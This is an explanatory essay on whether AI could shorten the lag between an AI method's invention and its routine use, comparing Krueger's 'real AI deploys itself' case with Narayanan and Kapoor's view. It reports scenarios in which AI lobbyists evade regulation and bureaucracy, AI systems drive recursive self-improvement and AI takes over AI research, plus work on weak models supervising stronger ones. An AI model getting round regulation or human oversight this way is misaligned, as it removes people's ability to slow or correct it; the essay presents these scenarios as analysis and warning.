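# Could AI shorten its own deployment lag? Automated research, automated selling and the human decision to adopt

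## What the deployment lag is and how to measure it

The deployment lag is the time from the first publication or internal demonstration of an artificial intelligence (AI) method to its routine productive use. In that time, someone has to turn the method into a product, someone has to decide to use it, and the people who use it have to fit it into their existing work. Economists have measured similar delays for older technologies, from steamships to the internet, and many lasted decades.

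AI systems can now do some of the work that fills the deployment lag, so people disagree about whether AI will shorten it. One side expects the lag to shrink as AI systems do a large share of the work of developing new methods and products (automated research), and find buyers, answer objections, negotiate and plan the installation (automated selling). The other side replies that people and organisations must still agree to adopt, and that their trust, purchasing rules and internal reorganisation determine how quickly they do. The two sides often measure different things, so the start and end points of the lag have to be chosen first.

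### Where the clock stops

Routine productive use is a demanding end point for measuring the lag, and many claims about the speed of AI use one that is easier to reach. The lag can be measured to the first product, the first paying user, widespread use, or a measurable effect on output, and these may be years apart. Electric motors had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station.

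The easiest end point, the first use of a technology by anyone in a country, gives the most dramatic figures. According to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. First use is a sensible measure of arrival, and WIPO treats intensity of use separately.

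A technology can arrive early and still be little used, so it makes sense to distinguish the adoption lag from the intensity of use. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that over two centuries poor countries' adoption lags converged with those of rich countries, while their intensity of use fell further behind. Lags account for a significant part of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity account for a significant part in the twentieth.

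### The four stages

Most of this debate now uses terms from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define *invention* as the development of new AI methods and *innovation* as the development of products that consumers and businesses can use. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology. *Diffusion* is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and it may require changes to laws, norms and the structure of firms. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example and a kind of measurement for each step. The table shows these alongside the four stages of the deployment lag.

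| Stage of the lag | Nearest term in Narayanan and Kapoor | Example | Way to measure progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Product development | Innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test whether a product helps professionals in realistic work |
| Decision | Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Integration | Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

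The decision stage includes procurement, the formal process by which an organisation chooses, checks, contracts for and pays for a product. The stage ends when every decision maker has agreed. A decision maker is anyone who must consent to the product's release, purchase or use. Many decision makers will ask for a track record, meaning observed performance in real use rather than claims or test scores. Friction is anything that delays adoption or integration once a usable product exists.

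The last row of the table is only an approximate match, because integration happens inside one organisation and diffusion happens across a population of adopters. One hospital may finish integrating a system before most others have considered it. An adopter's lag is the total length of its own four stages. Since an industry has as many lags as adopters, a single figure for the industry has to be labelled as the lag of the first, median or last adopter.

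Making a product available completes only the second stage. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion". Their best example is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which spend longer working through a problem before they answer. Almost a year after these models were released, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. A year later the figure had apparently risen only to 200 million, and two months is too short for people to rearrange their work around a new tool. The chart is still fair evidence of how quickly people will try something free and famous, but that is different from diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that instant availability probably made diffusion slightly faster.

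### One method, several lags

The transformer shows how far apart the end points can be. Google researchers published this neural-network design, which today's language models use, in 2017. It processes each word in relation to all the other words in a sentence instead of one by one in order. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that uses the design, as open-source software. On 25 October 2019 the company announced that it would use BERT in its search engine, beginning with English-language searches in the United States (Abril, 2019, *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here’s How*).

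That makes roughly two years from the transformer paper to a mass-market product, or one year from BERT. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* says that BERT would help its search engine better understand one in ten American searches in English. The launch required extensive testing and new hardware, because some of the models were too complex for Google's existing machines. But Google didn't need an outside buyer, since it had done the research, owned the product and made the decision itself. Users could also go on typing queries as before. A two-year lag under those conditions reveals little about the lag for a method that another organization has to decide to buy.

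OpenAI released ChatGPT five years after the transformer paper. OpenAI (2022) built it from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year, so the lag from trained model to public chatbot was less than a year. AIwire's *OpenAI's New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022) reported more than a million users within a week. None of them paid, because OpenAI offered ChatGPT free as a research preview. Google's search engine is also free to its users. The first paying user is a natural milestone for business software, but a poor marker of deployment for either of these products.

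By August 2024, seven years after the paper, 40% of American adults used generative AI, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Most used it infrequently, and their use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. The study put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each end of that range is exactly a quarter of the matching figure for hours, which suggests that the study calculated the gain from time spent with the tools rather than measuring economic output. By the strictest end point, then, the deployment lag had arguably not yet ended.

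In some fields, deployment of the transformer had barely started. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, including criminal risk and insurance risk. Most rely on simple regression models that are decades old, and they found none that used transformers. The transformer therefore took two, five or seven years to deploy, or has yet to be deployed, depending on the place and the end point. Even this range makes AI methods in general look faster to deploy than they are, because people trace the history of methods that succeeded, and those that never reach a product have no completed lag to count.

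### Two centuries of adoption lags

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) is the standard source for a wider sample, covering 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The working version with the same title (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) gives a mean of 47 years, a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39, so lags varied widely around the average.

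The lag in these estimates is the time between a technology's invention anywhere in the world and its adoption in a given country. Comin and Hobijn rarely observe the adoption date directly. They infer it from the curve of the country's use of the technology over time. Use climbs steeply soon after adoption and flattens later, so the steepness at a known date indicates how recent adoption was. For steam and motor ships, the method dates American adoption to 1813, 25 years after the first steamboat patent in the United States, and Nigerian adoption to 1959. Nearly a third of the 1,278 pairs of country and technology gave implausible results, with estimated adoption more than ten years before the invention. The averages use only the 836 pairs with plausible and precise estimates.

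Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies spread faster. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the average lag between its invention and its arrival in a country was 4.3 years shorter. This trend is almost the same before and after 1950, so the acceleration began long before computers and they cannot be its only cause. They add that the trend cannot continue forever. At 4.3 years per decade, a 47-year lag would fall to zero in about 110 years.

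*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the exercise to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found a mean lag of 41 years. The average was 51 years for the telephone, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. But some recent technologies still took decades, including electric cars (37 years) and solar power (56 years).

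Some of this spread comes from the choice of start and end points. Fink and colleagues count people as adopters of 4G if they live within reach of a 4G network, so they measure availability rather than use. They date electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, and a later starting point would have given a much shorter lag. Still, the broad contrast between networks and heavy equipment is credible, and AI software that runs on devices people already own should resemble the internet more than solar panels. The comparison gives reason to expect AI to arrive quickly, but it gives much less guidance on how long an organisation needs to make productive use of it.

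### What a faster stage does to the total

Suppose that a method takes 24 months to reach routine productive use in a particular firm: 8 months of research, 4 of product development, 7 for the decision and 5 for integration. The numbers are invented. If the stages follow one another, the lag is their sum, and speeding up the first two by a factor *s* gives

lag = 12/*s* + 12 months.

| Case | Research | Product development | Decision | Integration | Total (months) |
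|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 24 |
| First two stages ten times faster | 0.8 | 0.4 | 7 | 5 | 13.2 |
| First two stages instant | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Last two stages twice as fast | 8 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 18 |
| First two ten times faster, last two twice as fast | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 7.2 |

Making research and product development ten times faster removes 10.8 months from the lag, and making them infinitely fast removes only another 1.2. The part of a job that stays slow limits the gain from speeding up the rest, a relation computer engineers call Amdahl's law. After the tenfold acceleration, decision and integration make up 91% of the remaining lag, and halving them saves 6 months.

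The result depends heavily on the starting shares. The same tenfold acceleration would have left a lag of 6 months if research and product development had taken 20 of the 24 months, and 20.4 months if they had taken only 4. Calculating the lag this way cannot settle the dispute about AI, since both sides could accept the formula and disagree about its inputs.

Real stages also overlap. If the firm begins its seven-month decision as soon as the research is finished, while the developers are still building the product, the lag is 8 + 7 + 5 = 20 months, because the four months of product development run alongside the longer decision. Making research and product development ten times faster reduces the lag to 12.8 months. The whole saving comes from research, because the product would have been ready before the decision anyway.

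A less convenient kind of overlap arises when an early stage needs results from a later one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that innovation and diffusion form a feedback loop in which developers learn from use and apply what they learn to the next version. They contrast AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess within hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction but took more than two decades because safety limited how much driving each round could add. Suppose that, in the invented example, three of the four months of product development are spent waiting for experience from trial users, and that more computing cannot shorten the wait. Making everything else in the first two stages ten times faster then leaves 15.9 months instead of 13.2. Feedback of this kind therefore raises the minimum lag that faster research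 can achieve.

### The lag in months and the gap in capability

A lag measures time. It does not measure how much better the newest system is than the one in use, and the two quantities can move in opposite directions. If the best system improves by one unit a month and the lag is fixed at 12 months, the system in use is 12 units behind. Double the pace of research and it is 24 units behind, although it is still exactly 12 months old. In general,

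capability gap = pace of improvement × lag.

Comin and Hobijn use an equation of the same form to convert adoption lags into income differences. With American productivity growth of 1.4% a year and capital's share of income at 0.3, each additional year of lag lowers a country's income per person by about 2% (0.014 divided by 0.7). A country that was otherwise identical to the United States but adopted everything 20 years later would be about a third poorer. If productivity had grown twice as fast, the same lag would have made it more than 50% poorer.

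By the same multiplication, the gap in the 24-month example can grow even as the lag shrinks. If one unit is a month's progress at the old pace, the gap starts at 24 units. If research and product development become ten times faster, and the best systems improve ten times faster as a result, the lag falls from 24 months to 13.2 while the gap grows to 132 units. Firms would be taking up new AI methods in little more than half the time, but they would be further behind than ever. To keep the gap at 24 units, the lag would have to fall to 2.4 months, and decision and integration alone take 12 months in this example.

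## The two arguments, premise by premise

Anyone who expects AI to greatly shorten the deployment lag has to show that AI can speed up the decision and integration stages as well as research. Their opponents can accept almost any forecast of research speed, and their argument still holds as long as those two stages stay slow.

### The case for a shorter lag

David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, makes the most direct case in *The real AI deploys itself*. He starts from four frictions that people often expect to slow AI down: AI may have to learn from real-world experiments, businesses have to learn how to fit it into their work, leaders are slow to trust it, and regulation or bureaucracy may get in the way. He grants that these frictions will matter for AI "for the foreseeable future". But he thinks what he calls "real AI", a system at least as good as top human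 scientists and as quick to settle into a job as a star employee, could remove them so well that it would in effect deploy itself. He means this as a warning, since he expects society would then have no time left to slow it down.

Krueger's first premise is that experts can already smooth out many of these frictions but are scarce. His opponents Narayanan and Kapoor provide some good evidence that expert help works. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes OpenAI's forward deployed engineers, who work with customers to put its models to use. With the tractor maker John Deere, these engineers have worked directly with farmers on personalised recommendations for applying pesticide. OpenAI would have little reason to pay for this work if it didn't help adoption.

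It is harder to show that a shortage of experts causes most of the delay. If it did, organisations with plenty of experts should deploy new methods almost at once. Google had plenty of experts, yet it took about a year to put BERT into its search engine. That is fast by historical standards, and it is only one case, but it suggests that some delay remains even with plenty of experts.

Real AI would end the shortage, in Krueger's account, by supplying a different kind of worker for each friction. AI scientists would choose their experiments well and so need fewer of them. AI consultants would learn a customer's business by shadowing its staff and talking to them. AI salespeople would understand and address a decision maker's reasons for hesitating, and AI lobbyists would resist regulation and find ways around bureaucracy. Krueger adds that AI can think orders of magnitude faster than people,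 that copies can share whatever one of them learns, and that millions of copies can coordinate. Speed helps most with work that AI can do alone, and a faster salesperson would still have to wait if a sale depended on next month's board meeting.

Sellers would almost certainly use AI in this way. Krueger imagines AI companies offering free consultants, who would draw up a plan for each customer, and free one-month trials of an "AI workforce". The companies could send human salespeople, assisted by AI, to buyers who prefer to deal with a person.

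But Krueger acknowledges that skilled labour can also add friction, for example when a nonprofit shows that a company is breaking the rules. A buyer could use its own AI system to look for flaws in the seller's claims, and a regulator could use one to investigate the seller. Krueger replies that AI companies get the technology first, so anyone who wants to add friction has to catch up. That advantage is largest when companies keep their best systems to themselves, but deployment usually involves selling those systems to everyone, which shrinks the advantage.

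Krueger's final premise is that even people who mistrust AI whatever the salesperson tells them will face immense pressure to use it once their competitors do. Séb Krier, who leads policy development and strategy at Google DeepMind, thinks people are too quick to dismiss the obstacles to deployment by appealing to competition. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), he agrees that AI companies have strong incentives to see their systems adopted, but doubts that this makes the obstacles disappear.

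Crampton (2026) suggests in *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* that competition could spread the use of AI even if slow firms never choose to adopt it, because new firms that use AI well could take their customers. Surveys might then show that few workers rely heavily on AI, even though the firms employing those workers had captured much of the market. Crampton offers this tentatively and mentions a difficulty, which is that highly productive and far less productive firms already coexist within single industries. A large productivity advantage evidently doesn't always drive out less productive firms quickly.

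Competition can also hurt companies that rush, and both sides use Uber as an example. Krueger notes that the company broke laws to expand its ride-hailing network until customers were hooked and political opposition looked futile. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite Uber's self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to be sold. Comparing four self-driving companies, they note that the cautious Waymo came out ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They believe that safety helped cause these results, though four companies make a small sample. Breaking rules worked for Uber when the product was a familiar car ride with a human driver, but it is a much worse strategy for products whose failures can kill people.

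A reader of *The real AI deploys itself* on the forum LessWrong argued that weaker and more uneven systems will arrive well before real AI, so real AI would enter a world that had, with luck, largely adapted to them. Krueger thought this too optimistic about the very near term. He agreed that AI would improve gradually, but replied that frictions might start to disappear faster than society could keep up even before real AI arrived, which would shorten the lag.

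### AI as a new employee, and the boldest adopters

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar conclusion in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* by comparing AI with a new employee. Patel (2025) argues that a firm would find human-level AI much easier to take on than a person. The AI could read all the firm's messages and files in minutes and immediately acquire the skills of the firm's other AI workers. Hiring people is also what economists call a market for lemons, because employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones before they commit, and a bad hire is expensive. A firm that had already vetted one AI worker could start another copy. Patel also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects human-level AI to join the economy immediately, as highly skilled and entrepreneurial immigrants do.

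Hiring is quick partly because the firm has agreed on the job, found the money and chosen a manager before the new employee arrives, and because employment law covers most of what can go wrong. All of this may be missing for an AI worker. Someone must also give the AI permission to read all those messages and files, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that organisations may not want to share sensitive data with AI companies. They add that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, so even an AI that read its files perfectly would miss it.

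Copying workers also has a drawback. If the firm misses a flaw in the first AI worker, every copy will have it, whereas human employees tend to make different mistakes. A careful firm might therefore spend longer checking its first AI worker than it would a job applicant. After that, Patel is probably right that adding more AI workers would be far easier than hiring people.

Patel does not think present systems are anything like this. He calls it "cope" to blame slow diffusion for AI's limited value outside coding, because he thinks the models lack the necessary abilities. He describes a biologist whose work included looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that developers could easily train a model to do this. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a job contains many such small tasks, so building a training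 process for each one would cost more than it was worth. People learn these tasks on the job, and in December 2025 Patel thought AI might need another five to ten years to learn that way as well as they do.

If Patel is right, some of what looks like friction arises because AI systems aren't yet capable enough, as when a firm turns down an unreliable one. Better systems would remove this part of the delay without any salesmanship, so this part of the case for a shorter lag depends least on persuading anyone.

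*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, argues that the boldest adopters matter most. It accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of looking only at the most conservative adopters, such as hospitals and criminal courts. The group's own scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve, depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models. The group suggests that once these companies had AI far beyond human ability, they could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. It also cites $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies, which came sooner than its scenario had assumed. The contracts show that a cautious institution can decide to buy quickly, but they don't show routine use, and the group admits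 that it doesn't know all the details of what the military does with AI.

The boldest adopters set the pace for first adoption by definition, but they may have little effect on the median hospital's lag. The AI Futures Project can accept this, because its main claim is that a few powerful adopters could transform the world before most organisations had caught up. That claim gives no reason to expect hospitals to adopt AI faster. The group itself expects some laggards to resist for as long as possible, and it acknowledges more barriers in industry, especially where firms would have to build robots or refit factories.

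### The case that adopters set the pace

In AI as Normal Technology, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on AI's power are external to AI systems, so a system cannot overcome them merely by improving its own design. For example, they say that users need evidence that a system is safe, organisations have to change how they work, and some kinds of knowledge require experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policy, which societies will not and should not let developers scale up quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They conclude that AI's impact will be slow even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

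The weak point is the inference that an "external" obstacle is beyond the reach of better AI. A hospital's ageing record system is external to the AI that must connect to it, yet a better AI programmer could build the connection sooner. Krueger's argument is that expert work can remove external obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need obstacles that expert work cannot remove, or that people will not allow it to remove. They have at least one good candidate in air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the enormous costs of failing to modernise it have become apparent. They present this as a problem of coordination and institutional reform, which more engineers would not necessarily solve.

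Krier separates the improvement of models from their deployment in much the same way. He expects AI to make research faster, but warns that when AI does 95% of a process, the remaining 5% can set the speed. Deployment adds further bottlenecks, including court cases, regulation, old computer systems, cultural adjustment and political opposition, and he considers such bottlenecks "structural, not incidental". He takes seriously the reply that AI could bypass them. In the 1990s, Indian drug companies bypassed the bottlenecks of Western research and development by inventing vastly cheaper manufacturing processes. Even so, they needed years of trial, regulatory work and institutional change before they reshaped the industry.

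Krier gives the example of a person who asks an AI system to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The system needs a hundred times more computing power, so it pays a second AI system to build a data centre. The second pays a third to mine the materials, and the third pays a fourth to build a fusion reactor to power the mines. Trillions of dollars change hands, and no human customer has to buy anything to keep the boom going. Krier argues that the cure must still work in human bodies, satisfy legal institutions and carry a risk that people judge acceptable.

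The example is also a large concession, because AI buyers make nearly all the purchasing decisions in it. Each AI system would have to settle terms with the next but would not have to wait for a hesitant manager. Krier accepts that society's ability to absorb AI will not always be an important constraint, but he doubts that AI will produce ever-accelerating growth in the wider economy within this decade.

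A third version of the argument comes from Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities, who was responding to a viral essay by Citrini Research and Alap Shah (Fortune, 2026). The essay was written as if in June 2028, when AI had displaced masses of white-collar workers and unemployment had reached 10.2%. Citadel Securities' *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) objects that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption." In other words, AI that speeds up its own improvement need not speed up its own adoption, which also depends on physical capital, energy, regulatory approvals and organisational change. Flight expects use to follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then faster as costs fall, and levelling off as the market fills up.

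A technology can follow the same S-curve of adoption over two years or fifty, so the curve cannot show that AI will spread slowly. Flight's point about prices is more useful. Rapid automation would increase demand for computing power and raise its price, and firms will not replace a worker on tasks where the computing costs more than the worker. By April, Flight (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, was describing shortages of computing and electrical power as the main constraints on AI. Automated selling cannot relieve those shortages, but automated research might ease them by finding ways to do the same tasks with less computing.

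In a note to their newsletter guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved, with AI systems building better AI systems, which then build better ones. This is surprising because they also claim that their argument holds at any speed of technical progress. The best explanation may be that they are allowing for mistakes in the argument itself. A sufficiently capable system might overcome a limit that looks external today.

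The two camps later set out where they agree in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They use "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and cheaper. Both camps expect AI to spread fairly gradually until strong AGI arrives, as industries become convinced that AI is reliable and build the systems and working methods to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. This is a smaller concession than it seems, because it applies only if strong AGI has been deployed as well as developed, which would mean that deployment was fast.

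The deeper disagreement is about how anyone could build such a system. In the Asterisk statement, Narayanan and Kapoor say that developers will not produce strong AGI in a laboratory, because it requires a feedback loop with real-world use. The three signatories who co-wrote *AI 2027* thought strong AGI would more likely than not arrive within ten years, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, much of the slow work of deployment has to happen before Krueger's real AI can exist. He could then be right about what real AI would do, and it could still have little effect on deployment lags for a long time.

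### Which frictions skilled work can remove

"Friction" covers several kinds of delay, and a sudden abundance of expert labour would affect them differently. The table sorts them by what would end each one.

| Kind of friction | Example | What ends the delay | Does abundant AI labour remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of skilled work | Connecting AI to a hospital's old record system | More or better experts | Yes |
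| Missing evidence | Finding out how a diagnostic tool performs in real hospitals | Results from trials or use | Partly, through better analysis and experiments |
| Withheld consent | A manager who does not trust AI | The manager agrees, or others bypass or replace them | Only if AI can persuade people or competition forces them |
| Legal waiting periods | A fixed notice period before a new rule takes effect | The period ends or the law changes | Only if lobbying or evasion succeeds |
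| Physical time | Refitting a factory | The work finishes | Only slightly, through better planning |

The total lag depends heavily on how much of the decision and integration time comes from a shortage of skilled work. In the invented 24-month example, decision and integration took 12 months, and a tenfold acceleration cut research and product development to 1.2 months. Suppose the shortage caused 9 of the 12 months. Making skilled work ten times faster as well would reduce those 9 months to 0.9, and the whole lag would be 1.2 + 0.9 + 3 = 5.1 months. If the shortage caused only 3 of the 12 months, an equally capable AI would leave a lag of 1.2 + 0.3 + 9 = 10.5 months.

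Krueger's argument is strongest on skilled work. An AI workforce could write the software that connects old systems, prepare contracts, answer security questions and train staff. Small firms could get help that only large firms can afford now. The argument needs further premises to cover the other frictions.

Missing evidence is a mixed case. One example is the medical software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic found the tool accurate in its own tests, but according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is known too late for a useful prediction. A better analyst might have caught this mistake before release, so the problem was partly a lack of skill.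 But predicting how busy doctors would respond to months of alerts would have been much harder.

The AI Futures Project has a good reply when the AI needs the evidence in order to learn. Human teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so self-driving cars may have needed decades because current systems learn inefficiently from data. But buyers also need evidence. Even if a system learned a job in a day, a cautious hospital could still ask to see a year of safe operation before relying on it, and faster learning would not shorten that year. Krueger would have to show that buyers will accept some other kind of proof.

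A separate difficulty is that a decision maker can refuse even an excellent offer. Krueger's answer is better selling, backed by pressure from competitors, and each of these needs its own evidence. Refusal also becomes more likely as more people have to agree. If five people can each block a purchase and a salesperson has an independent 90% chance of persuading each one, the chance of persuading all five is 59%. At 99% each, it rises to 95%. An exceptionally persuasive AI could therefore make a large difference in organisations with many decision makers, if such persuasion is possible. Employees who start using AI without asking anyone avoid the problem, at least for the tasks they control.

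Some legal delays come from a shortage of skilled workers. A regulator with a backlog of applications and too few reviewers could use AI to clear it, and applicants could use AI to submit better paperwork. But a period fixed by law lasts just as long however quickly people work. Shortening it requires persuading legislators or breaking the law, as Uber did. Krueger discusses both options, but they depend on political success as well as ability.

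His argument applies least to physical delays. Krier points to limits on energy and on how fast manufacturers can build robots, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to help with the planning and bureaucracy around such projects. That would save some time, but physical steps such as letting concrete set would still take time. Office software on computers that a firm already owns largely avoids these delays, so it should be among the first places where abundant AI labour shortens the lag.

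People can also keep some frictions on purpose. Newman concludes in *Lab vs. Life* that Narayanan and Kapoor's case mostly depends on a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is to resist the temptation to abandon caution and remove humans from the process. Narayanan and Kapoor are open about the choice, and write that many of the limits on AI should be external to it. Krueger agrees that mistrust and regulation could keep adoption slow, but he does not expect this by default, because AI companies have a head start and society is not yet serious about slowing them down.

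## What automated research shortens

Automated research could bring AI into productive use sooner by producing new methods earlier, turning methods into products faster, and yielding models so general that they need little adjustment for each customer. Earlier invention alone does not shorten the deployment lag, because the lag is measured from when someone first publishes or demonstrates the method. Suppose AI systems discover in 2028 what people would have discovered in 2030, and the method still takes two years to reach routine use. It then reaches routine use in 2030 instead of 2032, but the lag is unchanged.

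Faster research shortens the lag only by speeding up the work that follows the first demonstration, such as making a method reliable and cheap enough for a product. Much of that work is programming and running experiments, and AI systems already do a lot of both.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes an R&D Automation Index that rates research and development tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, devised by the research group Epoch AI. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the work with full autonomy, which would have included finding the problem and deploying the solution.

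*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carry out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so Anthropic was using its own product to assess its own work. A small improvement in Claude could also have moved many tasks from collaborating to leading at once. Above all, a share of tasks doesn't measure speed, because a researcher may supervise Claude through a task that takes as long as it did before.

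The share of code that AI writes has the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The AI Futures Project cites a figure of 30% for Microsoft from that company's chief executive, Satya Nadella. AI can raise its share by writing long-winded code, or by producing lines that an engineer would have typed almost as quickly.

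Anthropic has also tried to measure speed. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March it polled 130 research staff about Claude Mythos Preview, then one of its newest models. Their median estimate was that they produced four times as much with it as they would have without AI, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

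METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. METR also thought the report overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

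Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast. By that estimate, an eightfold increase in code had come with less than a twofold increase in the pace of research. Even a doubling would save only 4 months in the hypothetical 24-month example.

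This is partly because Claude does best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the result. In one such test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

Anthropic also gave Claude agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little help) an open research problem: whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules,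 and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This matters for the deployment lag because a method that works only in a small experiment still needs more research.

Checking the work is another constraint. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude produces more code.

### From more code to finished software

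Outside the AI companies, most of the gain from faster coding seems to be lost before software is released. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who started using an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

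Three generations of tools together raised the number of commits (saved bundles of related changes) by 180%, but raised the number of releases (packaged versions of a program) by only 30%. The table shows the separate effects of autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and of agents that write and edit code alongside the developer. A pull request is a proposed change that is ready for others to review.

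| Output | Gain from autocomplete | Gain from agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The newest tools, agents that work alone on an assigned task, cannot publish a release themselves, so the 30% figure counts nothing for them.

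Developers may take up new tools when they are already busy, which would exaggerate the gains. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a popular tool that does not use AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits, far below the 109% in the table. The gain in releases is less certain, because it was 29% for users of Anthropic's Claude Code but close to zero for users of the equivalent tools from GitHub and OpenAI.

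Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each step combines the output of the previous step with human effort. In the model, θ measures how strongly a step responds to what it receives from the previous one, and σ measures how easily that input can substitute for human effort. They estimate θ at 0.75 and σ at 0.25, which makes extra code a poor substitute for people's attention. If human effort stays fixed, even an infinite amount of code can multiply the output of the next step by at most

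(1 − θ)^(−σ/(1 − σ)) = 0.25^(−1/3) ≈ 1.59.

The gain shrinks again at each later step, so an infinite supply of code increases releases, five steps later, by only about 9%.

Coding agents have already exceeded this ceiling. In the model, more code alone could have raised pull requests by at most 20%, but the agents in the table raised them by 65%. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also do some of the later work, and they think the gap between code and releases may narrow as agents take on more of it. The model is highly simplified and they fitted it only to autocomplete, but it helps show where people disagree about AI, because the ceiling applies only while people do the next step. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises firms to look for the places where people spend too much time and see how AI can help there.

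A new release can also fail to attract users. Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month before 2025's coding agents spread, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps received no more ratings in total over their first three months than earlier months' apps had, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which, and their data exclude software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses.

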